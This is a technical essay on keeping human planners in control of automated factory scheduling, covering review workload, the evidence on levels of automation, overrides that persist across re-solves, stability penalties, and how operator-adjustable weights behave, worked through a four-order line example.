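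### The time budget for review

Whether a person can review what the chosen mode sends her is a matter of arithmetic:

share of working time = changes per re-solve × time per check ÷ time between re-solves

Suppose the system re-solves every 15 minutes and changes 40 assignments each time, and each change takes 45 seconds to check. Checking them all would take 30 minutes, so the plant would need two people who did nothing else. A planner working alone could either spend 22.5 seconds on each change or check 20 properly and approve the other 20 unchecked, so her approval would be nominal however conscientious she was.

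Now suppose she reviews only changes that affect promised orders within the next two hours, and there are six at each re-solve. The review takes 6 × 45 = 270 seconds, or 4.5 minutes, which is 30% of the 15-minute interval between re-solves. This is feasible but still time-consuming. An eight-hour shift contains 32 re-solves, so she spends 2 hours and 24 minutes on review.

Forty-five seconds per change is also enough only if everything she needs is on the screen. If two of the six changes each take five minutes because she has to phone the warehouse, the review takes 13 minutes, and with a third call it would not finish before the next re-solve. A plant should therefore time some difficult checks before it decides how many changes one person can handle.

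The filter has to check orders' old start times as well as their new ones, or it can hide a delay from the planner. Suppose that on the four-order line, half an hour before A1 finishes, a sales manager raises B1's weight from 2 to 4. The best remaining sequence is now B1-B2-A2. A2 was due to start in half an hour but now starts in eight and a half hours and will finish four hours late. A filter that checks only new start times would show the planner B1, which now starts in an hour and a half, but not A2.

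A list of changes also omits orders that should have moved but didn't. If the material for an order is missing and the system has no record of the shortage, the order stays where it was and never appears on the list. Small delays can also accumulate unseen. Suppose the filter ignores any move of less than ten minutes and each re-solve delays an order by five. By the end of a shift with 32 re-solves, the order is 2 hours and 40 minutes late and has never been listed. Comparing each schedule with the last one the planner reviewed, instead of the last one computed, would reveal the accumulated delay.

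A filter cannot correct errors in the data it relies on. If the database wrongly lists an order as stock with no customer waiting, both the scheduling system and the filter will treat it as unimportant. A quick precaution is to add one randomly chosen unflagged change to each review. This takes another 45 seconds and will miss most individual faults, but it provides 160 checks over five shifts. If one in 20 unflagged changes were faulty, the checks would find about eight.

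### What more automation does to performance

Research on aviation and process control describes these choices more generally. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that automation can take over any of four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. On a production line, software might collect machine states, predict that A2 will be late, choose a new sequence and send the next job to the machine. In its slides, NASA reduces these to two stages, working out what is going on and deciding what to do. Each stage can be more or less automated. For action selection, the levels of automation run from offering a set of options to acting alone, so the four modes are roughly levels of that stage.

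A higher degree of automation, meaning later stages or higher levels, may improve results while the automation works and worsen them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which three of them had found such a trade-off in 2014. The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1:

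| Outcome | Correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload as people rate it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |

The figures measure how consistently the results agree in direction, but not how large the gains and losses are. The workload result is the least certain, because workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

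The trade-off was much stronger in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action. In six such experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the second figure is uncertain because only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. If this difference between the two kinds of automation is real, it matters for scheduling because any system that produces a sequence already selects the action, even in propose mode. To avoid that, the planner would have to build the sequence herself and use the software to check it.

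This finding also casts doubt on the idea that moderate automation avoids the problem. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (2022) describes a ten-level scheme by Kaber and Endsley, who found low-to-intermediate levels best and recommended that people keep the final decision. The meta-analysis, however, found no level below which the benefits came without drawbacks. It did support keeping people involved in choosing actions where a plant must be able to keep running by hand.

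Researchers dispute how far this applies to skilled staff. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments included non-students, and those four provide little evidence of a trade-off. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the effect with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation and did not have the expected effects on workload or failure handling.

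Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve failed to close, but the software guiding the crews kept working. The awareness questions covered which readings were important, not their current values. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. The first objection seems the strongest, because a study in which the automation keeps working can hardly show the harm of losing it. Both sides agree that realistic studies are scarce.

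A later experiment supports the trade-off, though again in a simulation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants controlled air traffic with automated help. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people who had worked with less automation resolved it faster.

None of these experiments involved a factory schedule. Planners usually have minutes to respond rather than the seconds a controller has, so a slow return to manual work may do less harm. The closest parallel in a factory is a server failure that forces a planner to sequence the shift by hand. A more common problem is probably a system that keeps running but produces a plausible, poor schedule, and performance after a complete breakdown is weak evidence of whether a planner would notice the poor schedule. Still,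 a plant that depends on being able to schedule by hand would be wise to let planners do it regularly on at least one line.

There is less evidence from scheduling. In *Design of Human-computer Interfaces in Scheduling Applications*, Prenzel and Ringwelski observed 35 people for a total of 105 hours using scheduling software with different support features. Schedule quality correlated with which features were available and how much people used them, although more skilled people may have used more of them. They conclude that operators should be able to choose the level of automation for each problem.

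Experience in aviation is also a reason to avoid rigid levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had prescribed fixed levels of cockpit automation and later let pilots combine functions as the situation required. A sensible compromise for a plant is to let any planner move a decision towards more human control, say from veto to approve, but require agreement for a move the other way. Without that requirement, planners on a busy shift could put every decision into audit mode.

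### Who decides when operators disagree

The four modes assign decisions to "a person", but several people may have a claim to the same decision, and they may disagree even when each is right about the facts they have. For example, the planner might want B1 next because its customer is waiting. The line operator might object that the fixture for B1 is cracked, and the supervisor might prefer A2 because the only worker trained on family B leaves at noon.

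Separating facts from priorities makes disagreements easier to settle. The person who can check a fact should settle it, so the line operator decides whether a fixture is usable and the planner confirms what the customer was promised. If people still disagree about which order matters more, the final decision can reasonably go to the supervisor inside the frozen zone and to the planner beyond it. The supervisor has to find people and materials for the next few hours, while the planner can see how a swap would affect next week's orders. If they haven't agreed by the time the job is due to start, the last released schedule should run unless someone has raised a safety problem, for which anyone may stop the line.

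Without such rules, the outcome may depend on people's status. In the research that MacCarthy describes, planners got things done by bargaining and trading favours through personal networks, and their success depended partly on their perceived status. These networks are useful, and a plant shouldn't try to abolish them. But a planner has responsibility without authority if she answers for late orders and any supervisor can overrule her. MacCarthy warns that firms need to look for such gaps between a planner's formal job and her actual role.

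There is no standard way to divide these decisions. MacCarthy cites a study of 12 small and medium-sized companies that make products to order, in which supervisors' roles and boundaries varied widely even between similar plants. New software doesn't have to centralise authority. In a lingerie factory that installed a material-planning system, drawing up the schedule became a more open, joint task for the production manager and the line supervisors. In *A Socio-Technical Approach for the Design of a Production Control System*, Slomp and Ruël argue that companies usually concentrate on the technical side of production control and should design the technical and social sides together.

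Some designs let workers choose their own orders. *AI-Assisted Integrative Workforce and Capacity Management* (Perevalova, Oette and Findeisen, 2025) describes an assembly plant where workers already assigned themselves two-hour tasks on a physical planning board. In the proposed digital version, a worker signs in at a shared screen and sees a ranked list of orders that she is qualified to do and whose materials and machines are ready. She picks one to start immediately or up to a week ahead. An optimiser then checks the choice against constraints such as working-time rules and machine capacity, and checks its effect on due dates. If there is a conflict, the worker sees the reason and some alternatives, and a team lead can step in. Planners set priorities and limits, such as the acceptable risk of lateness and how workers rotate, instead of assigning individual tasks.

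This reverses the veto mode, since the person acts and the software can flag problems. It also keeps the choice of action with people, which the meta-analysis would support for a plant that needs to cope without its software. But Perevalova and colleagues report no measured results, so it is unknown whether the plant would deliver more orders on time.

The design probably suits assembly work with short setups better than a line with long changeovers. On the four-order line, running B1 straight after A1 is feasible but raises the lowest achievable cost from 6 to 8. Workers may also leave unpopular orders until last, so someone needs the authority to assign them. The worker's freedom also depends on how accurate the list is. With the planned hourly updates to material status and machine readiness, the screen could offer her a machine that broke down 50 minutes ago and leave out an order whose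 parts have just arrived. If she can't choose an order outside the list, she needs a quick way to get the team lead to add it.

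## Building overrides that the scheduling system respects

An override has to survive the next re-solve, whichever mode a plant chooses for a decision. Dragging a job across a chart changes only the display unless the scheduling system stores the edit in a form that its next run must obey. The edit becomes a constraint in a solver, or a blocked choice in a dispatching rule or learned policy, which picks one job at a time.

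*Automated Conversion of Static to Dynamic Scheduler via Natural Language* (2024) describes the underlying task as a "minimum perturbation problem". The goal is to find a valid schedule that differs as little as possible from the current one after some constraints are added and others removed. An override adds a constraint, and lifting the override removes it.

### Kinds of override

The examples in this table use orders from the four-order line, but in a plant with several lines.

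| Override | In a solver | In a dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Lock B1's start at hour 4 | start of B1 = 4 | block any order that would keep the line from being ready at hour 4, then every order except B1 |
| Lock B1 to line 2 | machine for B1 = line 2 | block B1 on all other lines |
| Run B1 before B2 | start of B2 ≥ end of B1 | block B2 until B1 has finished |
| Forbid line 3 for B1 | machine for B1 ≠ line 3 | block B1 whenever line 3 becomes free |
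| Reject a proposal to delay A2 | A2 keeps its earlier time and line until a set hour | A2 keeps its place, and the orders that would displace it stay blocked |
| Suspend automatic release | no new constraint, but new schedules wait for a person | each line follows the last released list |
| Return to the last accepted schedule | jobs that have not started take their saved lines and order | block everything except the next job on the saved list |

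When the planner rejects a single change, such as the delay to A2, the system has to treat the rejection as a temporary constraint. If it merely discards the proposal, the next run will have the same data and will probably propose the same delay again. The system also has to re-solve with A2 in its old place, because other changes in the proposal may depend on the one she rejected. Just deleting the delay from the list of changes could leave two orders on the same machine at once.

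Learned policies already use a mask to block choices that would break a hard constraint, and an override can use the same mechanism. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. The policy gives each possible action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A mask sets the score of a blocked action to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. If three actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 1/3. Blocking one raises the probability of each of the other two to 1/2.

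Stappert and colleagues define two ways to combine masks. The first allows an action only if both masks allow it. The second gives one mask priority and applies the other only when the priority mask blocks nothing. The second method would be dangerous for overrides, because if the operator's mask had priority and blocked even one job, the system would ignore the mask that enforces the plant's physical limits. Both masks should always apply, and if together they block every job, the machine should wait and alert an operator.

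A dispatcher also has to block choices well before a deadline. Suppose B1 must finish by hour 8, and A1 has just finished at hour 3. If the line starts A2 next, A2 will run until hour 5, and after the changeover B1 will finish at hour 10. Starting B2 would also delay B1 until hour 10. The dispatcher therefore has to block A2 and B2 at hour 3. B1 then finishes at hour 8, after which an earliest-due-date rule picks A2 and then B2, for a total cost of 10. The override meets the deadline, but the rule doesn't search for the lowest-cost sequence for the remaining orders.

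Stappert and colleagues tested how masks affect learned policies in simulations of three problems, including a car paint shop where a buffer rearranges cars to reduce colour changes. Masks based on sensible rules of thumb produced considerably better paint-shop policies, but the researchers also warn that overly restrictive masks can make results worse. These masks were active during training, whereas an operator's override comes afterwards, so the policy has not been trained to work around it.

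In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) impose machine breakdowns through an external mask. They point out that a policy whose mask acts directly on its scores never learns the restriction, so it still needs the mask after training. This dependence suits a temporary override, because the policy should return to normal when the override ends. But the override also ends if the software that supplies the mask fails.

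### One override from edit to release

At hour 1 on the four-order line, A1 is running when the planner learns that the lorry for B1 leaves at hour 8. The scheduling system has no record of the lorry. Its schedule, A1-A2-B1-B2, finishes B1 at hour 10, which the objective function counts as two hours of ordinary lateness.

She first drags B1 ahead of A2, and the system should check whether the edit is feasible. A1 finishes at hour 3 and the changeover takes until hour 4, so B1 can finish at exactly hour 8. If loading takes half an hour, the plan is impossible, and the system should tell her before she promises anything to the driver. It would also be useful for the system to ask what she is trying to achieve, because "B1 second" and "B1 finished by hour 8" are different constraints. At the start of the shift, the first would have allowed six of the 24 sequences and the second 12.

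The next step is to work out what happens to the later orders. If the system moves B1 and keeps the others in their existing order, the result is A1-B1-A2-B2, which has a cost of 10 and is the same sequence that the earliest-due-date rule chose.

The system can instead add "B1 finished by hour 8" as a hard constraint and re-solve. With A1 already running, B1 has to come next, and the solver can still choose the order of the last two. It returns A1-B1-B2-A2, at a cost of 8. The planner can now compare three schedules:

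| Schedule | B1 finishes | A2 finishes | B2 finishes | Changeovers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the override: A1-A2-B1-B2 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| After dragging only: A1-B1-A2-B2 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| After re-solving: A1-B1-B2-A2 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The original schedule looks cheapest because its cost of 6 doesn't include the missed lorry. Re-solving around the deadline raises the calculated cost by 2, the cost of one changeover. The override is worth making if missing the lorry would cost more than 2 beyond the lateness already counted.

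The re-solved schedule has one fewer changeover than the dragged one. Total lateness is four hours in both, but re-solving puts all of it on A2, whereas dragging splits it between A2 and B2. If the planner knows that A2's customer will tolerate two hours but not four, she can also require A2 by hour 11. The solver will then return the schedule she first made by dragging, but this time she will have chosen it after seeing the alternative.

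If she accepts A1-B1-B2-A2, the system should check again that A1 is still running and A2 hasn't started, then release the schedule to the line. It should also store four facts about the override: its scope (B1 finishes by hour 8), its expiry (when the lorry leaves), its owner (the planner) and the version of the schedule that she edited. Most of the failures described below come from leaving out one of these.

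### Evidence on locking before optimising

Prenzel and Ringwelski also compared these two ways of working. Their 35 participants, students with no scheduling experience, planned routes for four vehicles serving about 25 jobs. They had at most 15 minutes for each of six tasks. One of the eight features tested, fixation, turned a chosen time or vehicle into an additional constraint for the optimiser. Another coloured the chart while a person dragged a job. Red marked positions that the job's own constraints ruled out, green marked positions they allowed, yellow showed where other jobs would have to move, and grey showed where the job could not fit at all.

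In tasks that prescribed particular start times or vehicles, people who could lock their choices before optimising produced shorter travel times on average than people who had to optimise first and correct the result by hand. Across the tasks, the two best combinations of features both included locks. One optimised the whole schedule and the other optimised only the jobs the person selected, but they did not differ significantly.

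People with only manual tools often reached a point where the remaining jobs no longer fitted, and they tended to give up rather than undo earlier decisions. People with the best tools used undo far more, because they would run the optimiser, check the result and undo it, repeating this until they were satisfied. An override function should therefore let planners try an edit and undo it before anything reaches the shop floor.

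The participants first did the tasks manually and then repeated them with automatic help, so part of the improvement may come from practice. Practice doesn't explain the advantage of locking first, since both groups in that comparison had automatic help. But the groups were small, and an experienced planner may know repairs that a student would miss. Driving between water-supply sites also has no direct equivalent of a shared changeover, although the sequence affects the cost in both cases.

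A plant doesn't always need to re-solve its whole schedule after a disruption. *A Recommendation System-based Framework for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Timetabling Rescheduling* (Ducharlet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to repair a disrupted maintenance schedule. The operator can optimise everything again, place the unassigned tasks one at a time from a list of suggestions, let the software take the best suggestion for each task, or continue optimising from the old schedule while locking selected tasks. Each suggestion is shown with its effect on the constraints, so an operator who chooses a worse-scoring technician can see the consequences.

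Ducharlet and colleagues tested the framework's speed and schedule quality on nine problems they generated based on a client's maintenance work, ranging from 50 tasks and three technicians to 1,200 tasks and 24 technicians. They compared 36 configurations of the method that fills in missing assignments, dropping the 12 slowest before the largest problems. Accepting the first assignment that did not worsen the score gave results about as good as checking every possibility, in much less time. Checking only the hard constraints was faster still but produced much worse schedules.

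These results suggest that software can fill the gaps in a disrupted schedule quickly without giving up much quality. The experiments included no operators, so they don't show whether people choose well from the suggestions. The framework also depends on a person to report the disruption, so it can't help with an absence that nobody has entered.

### How far a re-solve may move other orders

A re-solve can respect an override and still rearrange the rest of the schedule. To discourage this, engineers can add a stability term, which charges for changes from the old schedule:

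total = cost + λ × Σ |new start − old start|

The sum covers all orders, and λ is the penalty for moving one order by one hour. In *One machine rescheduling heuristics with efficiency and stability as criteria* (1993), Wu, Storer and Chang used deviations in start times as one measure of disruption. Geiger writes in *On the comparison of plans* (2010) that most later measures go back to their proposal.

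In the lorry example, A1-B1-B2-A2 moves A2 by eight hours and B1 and B2 by two each, for a total of 12 hours. A1-B1-A2-B2 moves A2 by six hours and the other two by two each, for a total of 10. The schedules' overall totals are 8 + 12λ and 10 + 10λ, so the first schedule has the lower total if λ is below 1 and the second if λ is above 1. With λ = 2, for example, the totals are 32 and 30, so the plant accepts a third changeover to avoid moving A2 by another two hours.

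A high λ reduces schedule nervousness but can also prevent useful changes. In the earlier phone call, A2's customer accepted delivery by hour 13. Once the planner enters that date, switching from A1-A2-B1-B2 to A1-B1-B2-A2 lowers the cost from 6 to 4 but moves orders by 12 hours in total. If λ is above 1/6, the penalty for moving them exceeds the saving of 2. The system then keeps the old sequence and delivers B1 late, even though it has the new date. To the planner, this would look as if the system had ignored her correction.

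No value of λ can outweigh the lorry deadline as long as the system treats it as a hard constraint. With λ = 0.5, the system would therefore pick the cheaper schedule for the lorry but not act on the phone call. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much disruption the moves would really cause. If A2's material is still in the warehouse and nobody has set up its tools, moving it by eight hours may cause almost none.

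The literature gives little help with choosing λ. *A Variational Quantum Algorithm for Multi-Skill Project Scheduling* (2026) recommends a value low enough to allow necessary changes and high enough to prevent needless ones, but leaves the term switched off in its experiments. A plant could instead re-solve 20 recent disruptions with several values of λ and ask the people on the floor which of the resulting moves would have caused them trouble.

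Geiger criticises the simple sum for treating earlier and later starts alike. Starting a job earlier often takes more effort, because material, tools and machine programs have to be ready sooner, while a delay already counts as lateness. Some measures therefore count only earlier starts. The sum also weights a change to a job starting in ten minutes the same as a change to one starting next week. In Geiger's own measure, the planner sets how much a change at the end of the planning period matters compared with one now. If she chooses 30% and the period is 12 hours, an hour's shift at the halfway point counts as √0.3, or about 0.55 hours. Geiger proposed this measure without testing it in a plant.

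Another approach is to apply a fixed penalty for each changed assignment, however far it moves. Timefold's *Non-disruptive replanning*, part of the documentation for the solver that Ducharlet and colleagues used, gives the example of a 1,000-point penalty. The solver changes an assignment only if the schedule improves by at least 1,000 points for each item changed, or if the change repairs a broken hard constraint. A fixed penalty makes sense where each change means one phone call. However, the two lorry schedules would receive the same penalty, because both move the same three orders.

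A frozen zone is stricter than either charge, but plants make exceptions to it. *Initial Assessment of the Influence of Robustness on the Weighted Tardiness* (Letonja, Furian and colleagues, 2021) describes a label-printing company with 11 machines that freezes one full workday to keep the schedule stable and avoid confusing staff. Rush orders can still enter the frozen day. In one example, a rush order delays the jobs behind it, and the system has to swap two later jobs outside the zone to keep one of them on time, which loses a saving in setup time. An operator who inserts a job into the frozen zone therefore needs to see how it affects jobs outside the zone.

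Whatever the penalty for changes, the system has to compare each new schedule with the last one that people received. If it compares with the last schedule it computed instead, and the planner rejected that schedule, the penalty will pull the next proposal back towards it.

### How overrides fail

The most damaging failure is when the system silently reverses an edit, because the planner believes she has dealt with the problem. The usual sign is that she makes the same edit several times in a shift. One cause is a system that uses the edited schedule only as a starting point. Timefold's *Real-time planning* warns that including existing assignments in the input doesn't guarantee that a job stays on its machine, and that only "pinning" the job does. Another cause is a function that ignores the lock. *PP-firmed date of the planned order is changed/rescheduled after production planning*, a support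 note from SAP, a large supplier of planning software, describes dates that move when a scheduling function runs, even though they have a "firmed" status. Planners therefore can't rely on the name of a status alone. Before going live, the plant should lock a test job, run every function that can change the schedule, and check whether the job moves.

When the system can't honour an override, for instance because the locked machine has broken down, it should tell the override's owner what it changed and why. Honda's North American test planners have used a scheduling system with a similar policy for six years. *Lessons Learned from a Schedule Optimization Tool for Prototype Vehicle Testing*, by Ludwig, Kalton and colleagues, reports that when a series of tests can't fit before the end of a project, the system lets it run past the end date and informs the user, so the planner gets a usable draft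 and knows that it misses the deadline.

Locks that work can cause the opposite problem if nobody removes them. Suppose the customer postpones the lorry to hour 12, but the requirement to finish B1 by hour 8 remains in the system. The plant will keep using a schedule that costs 8 when one that costs 6 would do. As such locks build up, there is eventually little left to optimise, and re-solves return nearly the same schedule whatever has changed. Some locks are also set automatically. SAP's *Detailed Scheduling Activities* states that the company's software fixes any operation scheduled during non-working time.

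A lock does less damage when its scope is narrow. In Timefold's software, an operator can pin a job only together with every job before it on the same machine, because the pin also fixes the job's start and end. Pinning the last of the four orders would therefore fix the entire sequence, whereas requiring it to finish by a certain hour might leave several sequences open. Each lock also needs an expiry, preferably tied to its reason, such as the lorry's departure. The system should remind the owner shortly before a lock expires, or the change will look like another silent reversal. When the owner goes off shift, the system should reassign her locks by name to whoever takes over, since someone has to know whether the reasons still hold. To measure how much the locks worsen the schedule, the plant can re-solve it once a day without them and compare the results, without sending the trial schedule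 to the floor.

Two people can also undo each other's work without noticing. At hour 2, the planner opens version 41 of the schedule and puts B1 next. The supervisor opens the same version and locks A2 into the same slot because the worker trained on family A leaves at hour 5. Each edit is feasible alone, but the schedule can't include both. If the system keeps whichever save arrives last, the person whose edit was overwritten will find out only when the wrong order starts. With a version check, the first save creates version 42, and the system shows the second person what has changed before accepting the second edit. The two can then settle the disagreement under the plant's rules on who decides.

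A planner's edit can also conflict with a run of the scheduling system. If a run takes three minutes and the planner makes an edit after one, the resulting schedule will be based on data from before her edit, so the system must check it against her override before releasing it. But in a plant that re-solves every five minutes, a strict version check would hold up almost every edit, because most would be based on an outdated version. The check should therefore hold up an edit only if something relevant has changed, such as a job on the same line, a shared tool or a deadline that the edit affects.

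An edit may also come too late because the job has already started. Suppose the line begins A2 at hour 3, and six minutes later the planner, whose screen hasn't updated, drags B1 ahead of it. The chart shows the change, but the machine carries on with A2. Even if someone stops A2 at once, the changeover takes an hour and B1 finishes six minutes after the lorry has gone. SAP's rules prevent some of this confusion. An operator can't change a finished operation and can reschedule the remaining work of a started one only after interrupting it on the planning board. Such rules depend on current data, so the system should check the machine's status again at release. Showing the planner how long an edit remains possible would help even more. Here the limit is hour 3, or earlier if workers begin fetching material or mounting tools before then.

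Finally, an operator may suspend automatic release and find that the plant has no workable schedule to follow. In a plant without a fallback, people tend to keep private spreadsheets, or leave automatic release on even when they distrust the schedule. The last accepted schedule is the obvious fallback, but it soon goes out of date. Suppose the line has run A1 and B1 under the override, and the planner returns to the original schedule at hour 8. The next job on that schedule is A2, which should have started at hour 3. The planner can no longer meet the old start times, and following the old sequence requires one more changeover than running B2 first. The system should therefore save a new copy of the schedule after every release, including releases that follow an override, and keep it somewhere accessible if the server fails.

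A saved list covers only the first few hours, after which someone has to schedule by hand. Without any decision support, Prenzel and Ringwelski's participants could not solve two of the six tasks within 15 minutes. Trained planners would presumably do better, but the plant should find out before a busy shift with 25 open jobs. It can give planners a simple dispatching rule and a tool that checks hard constraints without the optimiser, and include both in their regular practice at scheduling by hand. Restarting the system also needs a procedure, because the system may have no record of which jobs ran while it was suspended. Someone should update the status of those jobs and review the existing locks, and a planner should approve the first new schedule before automatic release resumes.

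## Letting operators adjust constraints, priorities and data

A lock corrects only one job, but many bad schedules have a cause that affects every job on the line. Suppose the four-order line is running slowly and each order takes a quarter longer than its standard time. An operator could move every order by hand, along with every new one that arrives. If she enters the slower speed instead, the next re-solve recalculates all their times. The best sequence is still A1-A2-B1-B2, but B1 now finishes at hour 12.25 instead of 10 and B2 at hour 14.75 instead of 12, so the sales office can warn both customers.

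Azani and colleagues treat letting planners set parameters as a way to use their intuition about the current state of the plant. But a wrong entry affects as much of the schedule as a correct one. How much freedom operators should have depends on what they are changing.

### Facts, limits, priorities and the status of a constraint

| What changes | Example | Who decides | Range | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
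| A fact | the line is slow today | whoever can check it | any plausible value, with unusual ones confirmed | the next measurement or the end of the shift |
| A limit | two hours of overtime tonight | the supervisor | what law, contracts and budget allow | the end of that shift |
| A priority | the weight of B1 | the planner | a fixed scale with few places at the top | the order ships |
| A constraint's status | B1's due date becomes hard | the planner for due dates, a process engineer for technical rules | only constraints on an agreed list | the order ships, or a set date |

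Operators should have the widest range of allowed values when they enter facts, because an unusual value is sometimes true. The scheduling system could accept anything between half and twice the standard time and ask for confirmation outside that range. Making entries expire matters more than limiting their range. If a slow machine speed entered on Monday stays in the system after the repair on Tuesday, the plant will quote later delivery dates than necessary for the rest of the week.

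A limit permits or forbids something, so the person who answers for the consequences should set it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) mathematically analyses a simple case in which an algorithm proposes a number, such as a price, and a person sets a cap that replaces any higher proposal. The cap usually brings no benefit if the algorithm approaches the best decision as its data grow and the cap doesn't improve. It can help when the algorithm lacks relevant knowledge, uses the wrong kind of model or relies on contaminated data. Schedules suffer from all three problems, but the analysis covers one number at a time, whereas a limit on one order can delay several others.

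Priorities determine which customers wait. A sales manager knows which of her own customers is most impatient but has little reason to care about a colleague's customers, so she should request a higher weight and let the planner set it.

Changing a constraint's status needs the most care. If the planner makes the due dates of B1 and A2 hard, the valid sequence with the lowest objective value is A2-B1-B2-A1, at 13, and it delivers A1 nine hours late. If she makes A1's due date hard as well, no valid schedule exists. The system should then show her that the three dates conflict and that she can resolve this by accepting B1 at hour 10, A2 at hour 11 or A1 at hour 11, because an error message of only "infeasible" would not show her what to change.

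If an operator makes a hard constraint soft, the schedule may break it, as at Infineon, so the system should list every such violation before release. Operators should not be able to soften safety or legal requirements.

### Why raising a weight may change nothing

The effect of a weight depends on everything else in the objective function. Let w be the weight on B1, which has been 2 so far. The original sequence, A1-A2-B1-B2, delivers B1 two hours late and needs one changeover, so its objective value is 2w + 2. Of the sequences that deliver B1 on time, A1-B1-B2-A2 has the lowest objective value. It makes A2 four hours late and needs two changeovers, so its value is 8 whatever w is.

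| Weight on B1 | A1-A2-B1-B2 | A1-B1-B2-A2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | B1 late |
| 2.5 | 7 | 8 | B1 late |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | tie |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | B1 on time |

The schedule changes only when w exceeds 3, though at exactly 3 the solver may return either sequence. An operator who raises the weight from 2 to 3 may see no change and conclude that the control does nothing. If she then tries 4, A2 drops from second place to last. Going from 4 to 40 has no further effect, so the full range of weights produces only two schedules.

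The threshold for w also depends on the stability term and the weights of other orders. With the stability term from the previous section and λ = 0.5, moving the orders by 12 hours in total adds 6 to the objective value of the new sequence, so w has to exceed 6. The effects of raising every customer's rank mostly cancel out. For example, if the sales office doubles the weight of every order and the stability term is left out, B1's weight rises to 4, but the extra weight on A2 raises the threshold to 5, so the sequence doesn't change.

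Sometimes a constraint keeps B1 from finishing earlier, however high the weight. Suppose the shift ends at hour 12 and the plant allows no overtime. The original sequence just fits, but any sequence with a second changeover runs to hour 13 or later, so B1 can't finish before hour 10. The planner needs the supervisor to approve an hour of overtime before a higher weight can help.

The system can prevent much of this confusion by re-solving in the background with several weights and showing the result next to the control, for example "B1 moves ahead of A2 above 3". If a limit keeps the order from moving, the system should name that limit. A plant with hundreds of orders would have far too many thresholds to list, but the nearest one in each direction is usually enough for the order the operator is adjusting.

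### Weighted sums, strict rankings and a choice of schedules

A weighted sum suits trade-offs that recur every day, such as changeovers against lateness, because engineers can set the weights once and test them on past schedules. It is a clumsy way to get a particular result. In the lorry example, two limits, B1 by hour 8 and A2 by hour 11, were enough to get A1-B1-A2-B2. To get the same sequence at the start of the shift by changing only the weights of A2 and B1, the planner would have to set A2's weight between 2 and 2.5 and make B1's weight more than 3 higher than A2's. If she sets A2's weight too high, with 3 for A2 and 7 for B1, the solver returns A2-B1-B2-A1, and A1 is nine hours late.

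Under a strict ranking, the system satisfies the first goal as well as possible, then uses the second goal to choose among the schedules that remain, and so on. If the planner ranks B1's lateness first, the other orders' lateness second and changeovers third, she gets A1-B1-B2-A2. She doesn't have to put numbers on the goals and can roughly predict the outcome. But the smallest gain on the first goal outweighs any loss on the others. If B1's customer asks for hour 7 instead of hour 8, the system switches to A2-B1-B2-A1 to save that one hour, and the combined lateness of the other orders rises from four hours to nine. If the planner sets a tolerance that lets B1 finish up to one hour late, the system returns to A1-B1-B2-A2.

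The planner can also wait to decide her priorities until she sees the options. A schedule is non-dominated if no other schedule is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. With the same three goals and the original due dates, only two of the 24 sequences are non-dominated: A1-A2-B1-B2 and A1-B1-B2-A2. She can choose between B1 two hours late and A2 four hours late with an extra changeover, without knowing that the threshold is 3. If each order's lateness counts as a separate goal, six sequences are non-dominated. A real plant can have hundreds of non-dominated schedules, so the system has to pick a few that differ in ways the planner cares about, and that selection limits her choice.

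Choosing among schedules works well for decisions in propose mode, such as next week's load, when the planner has time to compare them. In a plant that re-solves every five minutes, she would have to choose again each time, so she could instead choose once in the morning and have the system keep the corresponding weights for the day.

### Experiments with adjustable objectives

The closest experiment is a military simulation reported in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues. Thirty people each supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and, with permission, destroyed them. Software proposed schedules, which participants could accept, reject or modify. Ten participants worked with a fixed objective function, ten could choose one of five goals as the top priority, and ten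 could select any combination of the goals. A selected goal generally received a weight of 1 and the others 0.05. Each person completed two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the instructions changed every five minutes.

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups, though with ten people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. People who could choose only one goal found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their orders were to search, but three of them also destroyed targets while the rules forbade it. Nobody in the other groups did. The single-goal group changed the objective function an average of 28 times, compared with 12 in the group that could combine goals, probably because a single goal rarely described what they wanted. Those who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence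 highest, and they were better than the fixed-objective group at updating target information as new intelligence arrived, but they were no more satisfied with the plans.

Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions in advance. The interface that did not let people change the weights produced the best plans, judged by the two goals in their instructions, target value and mission time. But participants preferred the interface that gave them the most control, and later said they had also considered risk, which the two goals left out. The lower scores could therefore mean either that their adjustments made the plans worse or that the score was incomplete. A plant faces the same ambiguity whenever a planner's change raises the calculated cost.

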